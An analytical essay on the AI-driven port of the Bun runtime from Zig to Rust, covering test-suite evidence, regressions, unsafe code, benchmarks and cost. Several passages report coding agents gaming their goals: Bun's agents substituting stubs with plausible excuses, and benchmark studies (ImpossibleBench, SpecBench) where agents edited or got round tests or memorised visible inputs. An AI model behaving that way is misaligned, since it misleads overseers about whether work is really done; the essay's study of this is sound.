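The number of commits is a poor guide to who contributed what. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the port's history, found 6,667 commits stamped with universal time, which it attributes to Claude's servers, and 88 stamped with Pacific time, which it attributes to Sumner's Mac. It treats each of the 88 as a human decision. But a time zone only reflects a machine's settings, and Claude may have been running on the Mac too. Sumner's most important interventions were changes to prompts, which may have left no commit of his own. One of these, the ban on `git stash`, probably helped the port more than most of the 88 commits did.

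People also did little conventional code review. michaellady found no approving review from a person on the change that Sumner merged. Sumner says he read a lot of the code and checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies. He can't have read all of it, since a million lines in 11 days is more than 60 lines a minute without sleep. He had to rely on the tests and his judgement of the process.

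Some of what looks like help from the harness is the model's work, because Claude wrote the scripts that coordinated the other instances. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes the feature as Claude writing its own harness, and Sumner says that without the feature he would have had to write a harness himself. A person still decided what each workflow was for.

The model also did a narrower job than a Rust expert would in a rewrite. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), a benchmark of whole-repository migrations, includes a C-to-Rust port by Claude Opus 5 that passed all 4,184 checks but scored zero because the judges found it was the C program transliterated into unsafe Rust. Sumner deliberately asked for a close translation, which was sensible for a program his team must maintain. But Sumner's port is evidence that Claude can translate a large program faithfully, not that it can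 redesign one.

### Ordinary engineering or an expert's achievement?

The staged workflow can make the announcement more believable. Human teams also plan, try a small sample, review each other's changes and test the result, and people don't think less of their work for it. Sumner describes a process in which most of the early code failed and later passes repaired it, and much of that process is visible in the port's history. Readers would have had good reason to doubt a claim that one prompt produced a million working lines.

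If the checks are strong enough, it hardly matters how good the translator is. In *HEIMDALL*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) used a language model, which they treated as untrusted, to translate 115 small C programs that run inside the Linux kernel into Rust. A separate tool proved that 109 of the translations behaved like the originals, under stated assumptions. A reader who trusts the tool can accept those translations without judging the model. Bun's checks were much weaker than a proof, but they support its port in the same way.

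The staged workflow can also make the port look like Sumner's achievement. He created Bun, he had once ported a similar program by hand, his team had written a huge test suite, and he worked for the company that makes the model. He also recognised the signs when the agents took shortcuts. On this view, the port shows what an exceptional engineer can do with a powerful tool.

Both views can be true, because one is about whether the port is sound and the other is about what it took to make it. But they suggest different expectations for other teams. Suppose Halden, the invented company, wants to port its billing system. It has good tests, but the engineer who designed the system left years ago. If Bun's port succeeded mainly because of the passes and checks, Halden can copy them and should expect to succeed. If it succeeded mainly because of Sumner's knowledge, Halden's agents will also produce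 stubs with plausible excuses, and its staff may not notice them until customers run into the problems.

The false starts suggest that Halden's position is somewhere in between. Any competent programmer would have spotted the git problem, and the fix is now public, so Halden can reuse it. Knowing to distrust a long comment takes experience, though not with Bun specifically. Choosing the eight kinds of failure and judging whether a proposed lifetime made sense probably did require knowing the program. Some of an expert's skill can be written into the harness, so later teams need less of it, but the part that depends on a particular program is harder to transfer.

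Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, is the closest thing to a second operator. Anthropic reports that he ported an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He redesigned the program instead of translating it closely, and he had no suitable test suite, so Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results. He ran the whole migration three times, discarding the first two outputs. Claude then tested and repaired the port on four successive nights, so the work evidently took longer than a weekend.

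Krieger's port shows that the approach does not depend on Sumner, Rust or an inherited test suite. It is much weaker evidence that the approach would work for ordinary teams, because Krieger, like Sumner, is a highly skilled insider with access to the same models and colleagues. Anthropic says its developers migrated ten packages in a month, but it gives details of only two and does not say how many attempts failed.

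### Comparisons that would divide the credit

Three experiments on Bun would help separate the contributions of the model, the workflow and the engineers. Running the same workflows with an older model would show how much the new model mattered. Giving the same model the old code, the tests and a single prompt would show how much the staging mattered. Giving the model and the workflows to engineers who had never worked on Bun would show how much knowledge of the project mattered. Nobody appears to have published any of these experiments, perhaps because a run costs $165,000.

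Researchers have made the first two comparisons on smaller programs. In *Translator vs. Challenger*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had three models translate 100 C projects into Rust by several methods. The table gives the share of projects that passed all their tests.

| Model | Direct prompt | With repair of compiler errors | Full staged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24% | 55% | 69% |
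| Kimi K2.5 | 25% | 61% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14% | 48% | 54% |

The method mattered more than the choice among these models. The weakest model with the full method did more than twice as well as the strongest with a direct prompt. Most of the gain came from the simplest addition, showing the model its compiler errors and letting it try again up to five times. More complex methods were not always better. SmartC2Rust, another staged system in the study, passed fewer projects than this simple repair did with each of the three models.

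The full method also includes a form of adversarial review, in which one agent proposes general rules for translating C and another writes small programs designed to break them. When Wang and colleagues removed this adversarial step but kept the rules, the pass rates fell by 6, 13 and 5 percentage points. Sumner's reviewers challenged his porting guide in a similar way, so this result is some reason to think the reviewers helped. But it doesn't measure their effect on Bun, where they mostly examined code.

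These three models are all small or inexpensive compared with Fable 5, so the study may understate how much a better model helps. A direct prompt is also a low baseline, because the model could not run anything. A single coding agent that can compile and test its own work is a fairer comparison. *CodeMeepo* (Habibi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes one and uses the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, for every method. The paper's own system divides a port into milestones, reruns all the earlier tests at each one, and uses fixed rules, rather than an agent, to decide when to stop.

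The gap was small on simple projects. On a Java library that handles file uploads, the methods' results differed by at most one test. The hardest subject was a 15,554-line Python program that manages optical modules in network switches. The single agent's Rust version passed 27 of its 105 tests, a rival staged system called ReCodeAgent passed 53, and CodeMeepo passed all 105. On some other projects, the single agent stopped with code that did not compile, although it could have run the compiler. Much of a workflow's benefit may therefore come from repeatedly sending the agent back to work.

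Sumner did that job by hand when he caught the stubs. CodeMeepo automated a version of it. An agent that couldn't edit the code compared the port with the original and reported missing parts, which then became new milestones. The agent found four behaviours that no test covered. If this works on larger programs, teams without someone like Sumner will do better than the Bun port alone suggests.

CodeMeepo's measured lead may overstate its advantage. Its developers chose the subjects, wrote the tests for the network program and built their own version of ReCodeAgent to compare against. They designed CodeMeepo to use the test results at every step, while its rivals could run the tests but had no such routine. Bun is also about 34 times as long as the network program. *ReCodeAgent* (2026) has a useful control for this kind of study, in which a single agent gets all the specialised agents' instructions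 in one large prompt. If that agent does worse, the division of labour contributes something beyond the instructions.

The CodeMeepo result also shows why the model's share of the credit can't be stated as a percentage. Without the workflow, the agent lost 78 of the 105 tests, which would make the workflow responsible for 74% of the result. By the same reasoning, the model was responsible for 100%, because the workflow would have produced nothing without one. These figures needn't add up to 100% because each measures the effect of removing one part. It is more useful to ask how much worse the result would be with a different model or operator, and the answer depends on what else stays the same.

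However, some evidence suggests that the choice of harness makes little difference. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three general-purpose harnesses, including Claude Code, and found that none was consistently best. Switching harnesses changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) did find that changing the harness affected what the same model accomplished, but the researchers were testing a harness they had built themselves.

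These results are compatible with the translation studies. The three harnesses that Liu and Han compared all let a model work in a repository with tools, so switching between them is a smaller change than moving from a single prompt to repeated repair. Much of their evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are far shorter than porting a whole program. Even on these shorter tasks, one harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another model. A proper test should therefore run every model in every harness, as *Pairing Matters* (2026) does for lightweight coding agents.

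Fable 5's contribution is hard to isolate. Sumner used it for "much of" the port, so other models may have done the rest. Krieger gave the main translation to 12 instances of Claude Sonnet, a smaller model, and Anthropic advises teams to save the largest model for reviewing and for writing rules. If that advice is right, a new model's advantage lies more in planning and review than in translating individual files. But a better model can still determine whether a project succeeds at all. Carlini found that one version of Claude could build a compiler that worked on real projects, which its predecessor could not do.

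The operator's contribution is the least studied of the three. No published experiment seems to have varied the skill of the person running an AI port while keeping the model, the software and the workflow fixed. Such an experiment would not need a program as large as Bun. Researchers could ask ten engineers, some who know the code and some who don't, to port a medium-sized project with good tests, using the same model and scripts. They should record the final test results and how long each engineer takes to notice a stub.

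## What does a passing test suite show?

The best evidence that the Rust version of Bun behaves like the Zig version is the test suite it passed before the merge. On Debian Linux, 60,624 tests made 1,386,826 checks without a failure. The Bun team already had these tests, so Claude did not write them to suit its own port. They are TypeScript programs that use Bun from the outside, so they work the same way whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust. A test might start a web server, request a page and compare the reply with the expected one.

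There is less evidence for Windows. By Sumner's figures, the Windows run had 5% fewer tests than the Debian run but 27% fewer checks, so the Windows tests made fewer checks on average.

His statement that the port skipped or deleted no tests also leaves open whether anyone edited them. michaellady found three commits that changed tests in the 48 hours before the merge, and took them as a sign that the team was fitting the suite to the new code. One of them adjusted tests of deeply nested files. One such test gave Bun a configuration file with tables nested 25,000 deep and expected an error, because the old parser ran out of stack space, the memory used to track unfinished function calls. Changing the depth was reasonable, because the test failed only when the Rust parser, which needed less stack, read the file successfully.

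The titles of the other two commits suggest that they made the suite stricter, one by undoing changes to existing tests and the other by re-enabling disabled tests. The team seems to have been preserving its tests rather than loosening them, which readers can check by comparing the test files before and after the merge.

### Kelley's objection

Kelley, Zig's creator, thinks passing the tests isn't enough reason to trust the port's million lines of unreviewed code. Pointing to the many bugs in the Zig version, he asks, "What happened to the test suite being sufficient to catch everything?"

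He is right about the bugs. Sumner's own post lists 13 crashes, leaks and similar faults that the team fixed in the last Zig release, and calls them a small sample. The rewrite plan, partly reproduced in a Rust forum thread called *TWiR quote of the week*, counts 108 changes related to memory safety, about 88 of them in Zig code. Ordinary tests miss many such faults. One function leaked about 6.5 KB per call but still returned the right answer. The team also ran the tests with a tool that reports misuse of memory, but it can only report mistakes that a test triggers.

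Sumner never claimed that the tests would catch everything. He wrote that a change this large was bound to cause some regressions, and he also relied on adversarial review and on correcting the workflow when it produced bad code. Kelley's question still needs an answer, because the tests were the only one of these checks that did not depend on Claude's judgement.

The best reply is that a port has to meet a lower standard than a new program because it only has to do what the old version did. If the Zig version leaked 6.5 KB per call and the Rust version does too, the port has made nothing worse. The suite therefore only needs to find where the two versions behave differently, not every bug in Bun.

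A test suite can be good at catching translation mistakes even if it seems bad at catching bugs in a mature program. Developers fix the bugs that make their tests fail, so the bugs that remain are mostly the ones the tests can't detect, and counting them understates what the suite can catch. A fresh translation has all kinds of mistakes, many of them crude, and Bun's suite caught a lot of them. When the CI servers first ran it, 972 of roughly 4,170 test files had failures.

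The reply doesn't hold for the parts of Bun that the tests don't reach. The Zig code in those parts had been in use for years, and users had reported many of its faults. A close translation keeps the fixes for those faults if it is accurate, but nobody had yet used the translated code. If Claude made a mistake in the untested parts, no test would fail, and users would be the first to find it.

The Rust compiler closes some of this gap. A test checks one run of a program, whereas the compiler checks all the code it compiles, including code that no test runs. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) acknowledges that Zig has good debugging tools, but says they find mistakes when the program runs, while Rust finds many of them earlier. The rewrite plan estimated that 75 of the memory-related changes had fixed code that a compiler like Rust's would have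 rejected. Bun's tests had been worst at finding these faults. However, the compiler can't tell whether the code does what its author intended, and it relies on the programmer to ensure that operations inside unsafe blocks are memory-safe.

### Same text, different behaviour

Sumner writes that most of the 19 known regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. A close translation is especially prone to such mistakes because a reviewer who compares the two versions line by line will find that they match.

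One of the 19 was in the server that developers use while building a website. The server keeps a graph of the project's files so that when a developer edits one, it can update the page in the browser without a full reload (hot reloading). For projects that use React, one line of code both added a particular file to the graph and checked that it was in the expected position. That line was an assertion, which stops the program if a condition is false.

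In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always evaluates the condition before calling it, and that adds the file. Claude translated the line with Rust's `debug_assert!`, which takes effect only in debug builds, the slower versions that developers use to find faults. In a release build, the kind that users install, the compiler removes the whole line, including the step that adds the file. As a result, hot reloading could fail with an obscure message about a missing property when someone with a certain type of React project edited a file. A developer who tried to reproduce the fault in a debug build would have seen everything work.

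The suite does test hot reloading. One test makes 100 successive changes under Next.js, a web framework. But catching this fault required a test that combined a release build, Bun's own development server, a React page and the right kind of edit, and evidently no test did.

The placeholder of 64 in Bun's list of long file names, where the Zig code had 2,048, shows a different weakness. Sumner's figures fit a first list of 8,192 names followed by up to 4,095 extra blocks:

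- Zig: 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752 names
- Rust: 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 names

The lower limit also exposed an older mistake. Bun's code for the list was off by one at the end, and Claude had copied the error. In the Zig version, a project needed about 8.4 million long names to reach it. If one had done so on macOS or Linux, Bun would have written past the end of the list, because the team's release builds for those systems left out the check that prevents this. Rust keeps the check, so large projects that passed 270,272 names crashed instead, which is bad for the user but better than silently corrupting memory.

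Only a test that loaded more than 270,000 long file names in one run could have caught the placeholder, and nobody had a reason to write one when the limit was 8.4 million. Over a million checks missed it, but a person searching the code for unfinished work could have found it in minutes, because the comment beside the number described it as a stand-in.

Two smaller regressions would have been easier to catch. Bun crashed on certain text files with an odd number of bytes, where the Zig version had ignored the last byte. It also printed the package name oxfmt as "oxfmtr", because the code that handles coloured text now processed the package name along with the message around it. Comparing the full output of both versions on the same input would have exposed either fault, if the input included such a file or command. michaellady notes that the port's workflow did not make this comparison. It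 used the tests as its only standard, so the two versions could differ in any detail the tests did not check. The Bun team did compare full outputs in its later port of Microsoft's type checker.

The 19 known mistakes that got past the tests can't settle the argument with Kelley, because nobody counted the mistakes that the tests stopped. The 972 failing files can't replace that count, since one mistake can break hundreds of files and one file can fail for several reasons. The figure of 19 also depends on who was trying the new version between May and July. A fault that affects only unusual projects may take much longer to be found.

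### A memory error in safe code

The Miri report of 15 May, the day after the merge, concerned the guarantee that had drawn Sumner to Rust, which is that code without unsafe blocks should not be able to cause undefined behaviour, even if its author is careless. A function is called unsound if calling it from safe code can break this guarantee.

Bun had such a function, `PathString::init`. A PathString holds the address of some text instead of a copy. An ordinary Rust reference does the same, but it also carries a lifetime, which lets the compiler reject any program that uses the reference after the text has been freed. `PathString::init` discarded the lifetime. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks*, an AI-generated summary of the report, describes the report's example, which made a PathString from a piece of memory, freed the memory and then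 asked for the text. The compiler accepted the example, which itself contained no unsafe block, and the program read the freed memory.

The example proves that a programmer could misuse the function, but not that Bun ever did. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (Abhay's KB, 2026), another automatic summary, adds that the fault appears only under specific patterns of use. If Bun's code always kept the text in memory long enough, every test would pass and users would notice nothing. But the compiler could no longer guarantee that, so anyone calling the function had to ensure it themselves, as in Zig.

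The person who reported the fault blamed AI-assisted coding and urged the team to bring in an experienced Rust developer. The style of the port explains the fault at least as well. Sumner had asked for Rust that looked like the Zig, but Zig has no lifetimes, so the port had to reconcile that style with Rust's lifetime rules. An expert asked to translate that closely might have written the same function, but would probably have marked it unsafe.

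The Bun team's automated account proposed that repair. Marking a function unsafe doesn't change what it does, but it requires every caller to write an unsafe block and take responsibility for keeping the text alive. The danger remains but becomes easy to search for. A deeper repair gives the type a proper lifetime. *Bun tightens parsing, hashing, and HTTP paths* (2026), an outside log of changes to Bun, records Sumner doing this later in May for StringJoiner, a part of Bun that assembles long pieces of text, and describes the result as much harder to misuse.

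PathString was not an isolated case. A week after the merge, Bun's team published an AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. The audit proposed replacing about 9,300 of them with safe code, but the first of its eight steps was to repair "the safe functions that are wrong today". The port had already passed its whole test suite when the audit found these functions.

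No test can catch some faults of this kind. Besides the 23 places where a false promise of exclusive access had already produced wrong machine code, the agents searching for them during the port found 46 where the promise was also false but the compiler happened not to exploit it. According to michaellady, the agents warned in their report that these 46 could start to misbehave after a small change in how the compiler optimises code. The program that the tests ran was correct in those places, but a later build from the same source might not be. The team later changed the tool that generates much of this code, so that most functions called from JavaScript no longer make the promise.

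### Checks the team added later

In the week of the merge, the team began running Miri itself. *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB*, from the same outside log, reports that this led to a fix for a serious fault in HiveArray, one of Bun's data structures. A separate change removed undefined behaviour from a function that reads files.

Rust's *Miri* explains that the tool runs a program or its tests, so it checks only the operations that the tests perform. The team runs it on selected pure-Rust parts of Bun, but most of Bun's unsafe blocks are elsewhere. Sumner says that 78% of the unsafe blocks are a single line, typically one that handles a pointer from C++ or calls a C library. Miri is a real improvement over having no such check, but it leaves out much of the code most likely to need one.

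Security reviews found more problems. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) reports that the team patched 36 reachable security issues in the week of the merge. It is unclear how many came from the port and how many Claude had copied from the Zig code. michaellady also counts 36 automatic fixes, but says the team dropped three because they were wrong. One would have created a new use-after-free, one stored a reference to data that might not last long enough, and one did not fix the vulnerability it targeted. By July, Sumner counted 11 rounds of security review, all by an Anthropic product.

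The team also started fuzzing every parser in Bun around the clock. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, favouring those that reach code it has not yet run. By July it had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. Fuzzing is good at finding crashes but poor at finding wrong answers, because the fuzzer usually has no right answer to compare against. It would probably find a crash on an odd number of bytes but miss an error like "oxfmtr".

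Sumner writes that the team was already fuzzing Bun's runtime functions continuously when Bun was written in Zig, but Kelley writes that the team told Zig's developers on calls that it was not fuzzing anything. Both accounts could be true of different times, but neither gives dates.

### How much can zero failures prove?

Statistics gives an exact answer for one simple case. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the occasions when people use it, and someone tries it on n occasions chosen at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at the usual 95% level, set that chance to 5%:

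(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

For example, if Halden, the invented company with the billing system, runs 3,000 randomly chosen past invoices through the old and new systems and finds no differences, it can be 95% confident that the new system gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 such invoices wrong. At 200,000 invoices a month, that still allows up to 200 mistakes a month. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, Halden would need to test 300,000 invoices. This is practical for a port because the old system supplies the expected answers. For a from-scratch build, someone might have to work out every answer by hand.

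The formula can't give a meaningful failure rate for Bun, because Bun's tests are not a random sample of what people do with it. It would give a rate below about 1 in 20,000 using Bun's 60,624 tests, or below about 1 in 460,000 using its 1,386,826 checks.

Developers write tests for features they have just built, bugs they have just fixed and cases that worry them. Strange inputs are therefore more common in a test suite than in real use, which can make the suite harsher. But ordinary combinations of features are often missing, because there are too many of them and no single one looks suspicious. A test makes about 23 checks on average, but they aren't independent. When the test's setup works, most of them are likely to pass or fail together.

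There may not be a single failure rate that applies to every project. The file-name limit never affected a project with 10,000 long names but stopped a project with 300,000 every time its developers ran Bun, so an average of the two rates would describe neither project. A company deciding whether to adopt the port would learn more from a few thousand runs of its own software than from a million of the Bun team's checks.

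The formula also assumes that the program stays the same during the trial. Bun's workflow collected each failure, had an agent fix it and reran the tests until none failed. Because the workflow stopped only at zero failures, the port could not have reached the merge with any other result, and that result shows much less than it would have on a first run.

### Tests that the builder can't see

The usual remedy is to set an exam with new questions. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, call the tests available to the builder visible and those kept from it hidden, or held-out. If both sets come from the same specification, the difference in results is the evaluation gap:

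evaluation gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

A program counts as passing only if it passes every test in the set. If agents write 50 programs, of which 48 pass all the visible tests and 30 pass all the held-out ones, the gap between the two pass rates is 96% − 60%, or 36 percentage points. A gap near zero means that success on the visible tests is a fair guide to success on the held-out ones.

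Many programs can pass a given set of tests, but only some of them do what the specification requires. An agent can produce a wrong one without any trickery. If it misreads the specification, it may write the same mistake into both the program and the tests, which then pass. Bun's port was less exposed to this because it inherited its tests. But an agent instructed to make the tests pass also has no incentive to get anything else right.

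Sion and April discuss two benchmarks that test for this problem. SpecBench, by Zhao and colleagues, gives coding agents a specification in ordinary language and a set of visible tests, then checks their programs with held-out tests that combine features. On large systems tasks, leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but failed held-out ones. Some of their programs had incomplete features, and some had memorised the inputs in the visible tests. The gap between visible and held-out results grew with the size of the code.

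ImpossibleBench, by Zhong and colleagues, gives agents tests that contradict their specifications, so an agent that follows the specification must fail. Any pass means that the agent took a shortcut, and agents frequently did so by changing the tests or getting round them. However, an agent that sees a test contradict its instructions might reasonably treat the test as what its user wants. The results show that agents will put passing above the specification, but not how often they would do so when an honest solution exists.

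Bun's agents could read the Zig code, so translating it would have been easier than cheating by memorising the inputs of 60,000 tests. That is a good reason to expect a smaller gap than on SpecBench, where agents had to work out the program for themselves. But Bun is very large, and its agents did replace functions with stubs when their goal was to make the code compile.

Nobody has published held-out results for the port, so its evaluation gap is unknown. The gap is not zero in practice, since the merged version would have failed a held-out suite that tested for even one of the 19 regressions. Tests from outside the project are a partial substitute. Bun runs tests from Node.js, the program it aims to replace, and Jarred and colleagues report that in version 1.4 seven major modules each pass 97% of Node's own tests. These results show how much a perfect score depends on who chose the tests.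 However, Node's tests are not hidden, since the team works to pass them, and a failure may only mean that Bun has never matched Node on some point.

Another approach is to plant faults in a program and see whether its tests detect them. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small AI-written services and counted how many different sets of tests detected. The services were correct beforehand and had passed the tests written by the agent that built them. But those tests missed faults that involved subtle interactions, and tests written by a second agent, which started afresh from the specification, caught more of them. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006). So an agent can write a correct program but leave it with tests that would miss some faults introduced later.

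This matters for Bun because the same suite now checks every later change, and agents propose dozens a day. Someone could measure the suite's strength by planting random faults in the Rust code and counting how many make at least one test fail. The 19 known regressions would not work as the sample, because the suite missed all of them.

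## Which gains and costs belong to the rewrite?

Bun keeps changing, which also makes it hard to tell what the port itself achieved. In July, under the heading "Bun is better in Rust", Sumner compared version 1.3.14, the last in Zig, with a development build of 1.4.0. By then the team had been working on the Rust code for eight weeks, so the differences he attributed to Rust also include the results of that work.

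A fair test would isolate the rewrite by building Bun from the last commit before the merge and from the merge itself, with equivalent settings, and running both on the same machine. Both versions are public, but nobody seems to have published such a test. The nearest thing is Sumner's description of the change he merged in May, which Hulk in Public quotes in *I've Given Up on Bun*. Sumner wrote that the program was 3 to 8 MB smaller and that the benchmarks were "between neutral and faster", which is less impressive than the figures that came later.

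### Size

On Linux, Bun shrank from 88 MB to 70 MB between version 1.3.14 and July. Sumner credits 6.8 MB of the reduction to the initial port. Much of the rest came from identical code folding, in which the linker (the tool that joins compiled parts into one program) keeps only one copy of functions with the same instructions. The team also removed unused data from ICU, a library for handling different languages, and compressed some of what remained.

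Kelley objects that this later work had nothing to do with the rewrite, and that the team should have done it in Zig years ago. He is right that the work was unrelated to the rewrite, since linkers can fold identical code from many languages and ICU is a separate library.

The first 6.8 MB of the reduction is harder to attribute. Sumner says the Zig version was larger mostly because it overused comptime, a Zig feature that runs code during compilation and can generate many variants of the same function. Kelley says Zig's developers had warned the Bun team about this for years. Both therefore agree that the Zig program could have been smaller. The reduction counts as a gain from the port, because the warnings had not led to it, but it doesn't show that Rust programs are smaller than Zig ones.

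The last Bun release written in Zig had also made Bun smaller, according to its release notes, *Bun v1.3.14* (Jarred Sumner, 2026). The table lists that reduction with the later ones. Its release figures are for x64 processors on Linux and Windows and Apple processors on macOS.

| Change in program size | Linux | Windows | macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by 1.3.14, still in Zig | −8.6 MB | −17.7 MB | little change |
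| Initial port to Rust | −6.8 MB | −3.8 MB | −5.5 MB |
| From 1.3.14 to the July build | −18 MB | −18 MB | not given |
| From 1.3.14 to the August release | −11.5 MB | −9.1 MB | +1.0 MB |

On Linux and Windows, one ordinary Zig release reduced Bun's size more than the port did. By August, Bun had regained some of the size it lost in July, probably because the team had added features. Anyone who compared only the macOS releases would wrongly conclude that the port made Bun bigger, just as it would be wrong to credit the port with every reduction.

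### Speed

Sumner's five web-server tests ran 2.8% to 4.8% faster on the Rust version, and three common build tasks improved by 2.2% to 4.7%. He gives the server results as averages of three rounds without saying how much the rounds varied, so the smallest gains may be partly noise, although all eight tests improved.

His explanation is link-time optimisation between Rust and C++. A compiler normally optimises each part of a program separately. Link-time optimisation lets it work across parts, for example by copying a short C++ function into the Rust code that calls it, which avoids the overhead of the call. Bun's own code constantly calls C and C++ libraries, so it stands to benefit.

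Kelley replies that Zig has supported link-time optimisation for as long as Bun has existed. He adds that his team probably advised Sumner to try it and that "you didn't listen". But the Bun team had turned it on. According to the release notes for Bun 1.3.14, link-time optimisation between Zig and C++ on Linux raised web-server throughput by 3.5%.

Kelley is right that the optimisation did not require Rust, but wrong that Bun had ignored it. Sumner ran his comparison on Linux, where the Zig version already had the optimisation, so it can't explain the difference unless it works better in Rust. *2026 W22* (2026), a weekly log of changes to Bun, lists the optimisation in late May as "back on Linux", so the Rust version seems to have lost it for a while. The same log lists faster code for handling web headers, text and binary data, which could account for some of the gain.

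AkitaOnRails, who supports the rewrite, accepts the numbers but doesn't attribute them to Rust alone. He points to Bun's build settings. By default, Rust's build tool would have optimised Bun as about 1,680 separate units, but the team changed the settings to combine them into one, as Zig had done. With the default settings, the port might well have been slower than the Zig version, so some of the Rust version's speed comes from the team's tuning of the build.

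One gain seems to come from Rust's compiler. Bun's parsers now use less stack space because the compiler marks when a function has finished with a variable, so another variable can reuse the space. AkitaOnRails notes that Zig still has an open issue about this. The Bun team had worked around the problem by splitting large functions by hand.

### Memory

The largest improvement in the July post concerns Bun's bundler, which combines a project's files. Sumner had it build the same 60-module project 2,000 times in one process:

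| Builds | Bun 1.3.14 | Bun 1.4.0 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,914 MB | 526 MB |
| 1,000 | 3,506 MB | 586 MB |
| 2,000 | 6,745 MB | 609 MB |

The Zig version leaked about 3 MB with every build, while the Rust version's memory use levelled off. The leak is clearly gone, but it is less clear why, as with Prisma's leak test.

The team found leaks like this by improving its use of LeakSanitizer, a tool that reports memory a program failed to free. Someone had tried to fix this leak in Zig. Sumner says the team did not merge that fix because Zig has no equivalent of Drop, Rust's automatic cleanup, which made it harder to be confident the fix was safe. The caution was reasonable, because a mistake in freeing memory can turn a slow leak into a crash.

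This is a better argument for Rust than the size or speed figures, because it explains why the same team left a known fault alone in one language and repaired it in the other. But it depends on Sumner's account of the team's confidence, which a benchmark can't test. Kelley would say that the team could have gained that confidence by spending more time on the Zig code. He complains more generally that Sumner presents a choice between a style guide and a new language, when the main way to remove bugs is to assign engineers to them. He cites TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig, as a project that did so.

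The team had fixed a similar problem in Zig just before the port. Bun used to create a new set of encryption settings for every secure connection, even when the settings were identical. In an example from the 1.3.14 notes, opening 1,000 connections used about 1 GB of memory before the fix and 168 MB after. Large memory savings were therefore possible without Rust, though these came from sharing data rather than cleaning up more reliably.

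Most of the larger gains in the August release had causes other than the rewrite. Jarred and colleagues report 13% to 48% lower peak memory in seven web-server tests and five times lower CPU use for an idle server. They credit these gains mainly to a different memory allocator (the code that hands out and reclaims memory) for the JavaScript engine and to changes in when the engine looks for memory to free. The rewrite did not touch the engine. Some of their comparisons also use "Bun 1.3" as the baseline without specifying the release, so the reported gains may include improvements the team made in Zig. Willison noticed that the announcement played down the rewrite, which seems fair given how much else had changed.

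Independent benchmarks of the release are scarce. Four Signals' *Bun 1.4's Rust rewrite cuts script startup time* (2026) summarises one by Alex Georgiev. He found that start-up fell from 10.5 to 4.2 milliseconds, close to the team's result of 10.9 to 5.1. Idle memory fell from 34.9 to 19.0 MB, and idle CPU use fell by a factor of 2.5, half the improvement the team had announced. He also found a regression in which Bun, when run under the name `node`, now silently ignores the `.env` file where many projects keep their settings.

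Georgiev's test is good evidence that Bun 1.4 is faster than its predecessor, but the headline credits the rewrite with the whole speedup. He found that throughput doubled on a simple server, whereas Sumner's July tests, which already used the Rust version, showed gains of under 5%. Either something that changed after July caused the larger gain, or the two men tested very different things. Neither explanation supports crediting Rust with the doubling.

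### Compile time

Kelley noticed that Sumner's post left out compile time, which matters to anyone who works on the code. He timed Zig's own compiler, a project of about 600,000 lines. Building it from scratch took 16 seconds, and rebuilding it after a small edit took 90 milliseconds. He asked for the same measurements of the Rust version of Bun.

Sumner had given a rough answer in May. He wrote that compile time was "basically the same as in zig using our faster zig compiler", and that the standard Zig compiler would have been slower than Rust. A reader copied his answer into a Hacker News thread where Sumner was taking questions as Jarred. Another reader called it partly disingenuous, because Bun used an outdated version of Zig. Nobody seems to have published detailed timings of the Rust version since Kelley asked.

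Bun's "faster zig compiler" was the team's modified copy of the Zig compiler. In the forum thread *Bun's Zig fork got 4x faster compilation times*, a Zig developer says this copy compiled Bun in about 20 seconds, which he calls an unacceptable wait for every rebuild. He edited the source of Zig's compiler several times, and each rebuild with Zig 0.16 took less than 0.4 seconds. He also warns that the Bun team's changes could make compilation fail at random.

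If Sumner's answer still holds, the port did not make compiling slower than it was with the Zig setup the team actually had. Compared with moving Bun to Zig 0.16, the port may lose the team a lot of time, because developers and agents rebuild the program many times a day. However, the Zig developer measured a different program, and the fastest way of compiling was not yet stable on ARM processors.

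### The bill

Sumner gives the port's token counts and a total of about $165,000, but not the prices he used. His total can be reproduced almost exactly with prices of $10 per million input tokens, $50 per million output tokens and $1 per million cached tokens, which the model has processed before. Fable 5.1 had the same input and output prices, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last column uses the lower prices of Fable 5.2.

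| Tokens | Number | Cost at the inferred prices | Cost at Fable 5.2 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 5.9 billion | $59,000 | $47,200 |
| Cached input | 72 billion | $72,000 | $14,400 |
| Output | 690 million | $34,500 | $27,600 |
| Total | | $165,500 | $89,200 |

Only about a fifth of the bill was for tokens Claude wrote, and the rest was for tokens it read. The same tokens would now cost 46% less, though a newer model might use more or fewer. Gergely points out that Anthropic sells tokens at a margin, so its own cost was lower than the list price.

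Dividing $165,000 by the 1,009,272 added lines gives about 16 cents a line, but this is a poor measure of value. An agent that spent twice as much and wrote twice as many lines to produce the same program would have the same cost per line.

The bill also leaves out several costs:

- **Testing.** A full CI run split Bun's tests into 142 jobs across six platforms, and Sumner's chart covers 135 builds that ran at least some of them. He gives no cost for these or for the rented server on which the agents worked.
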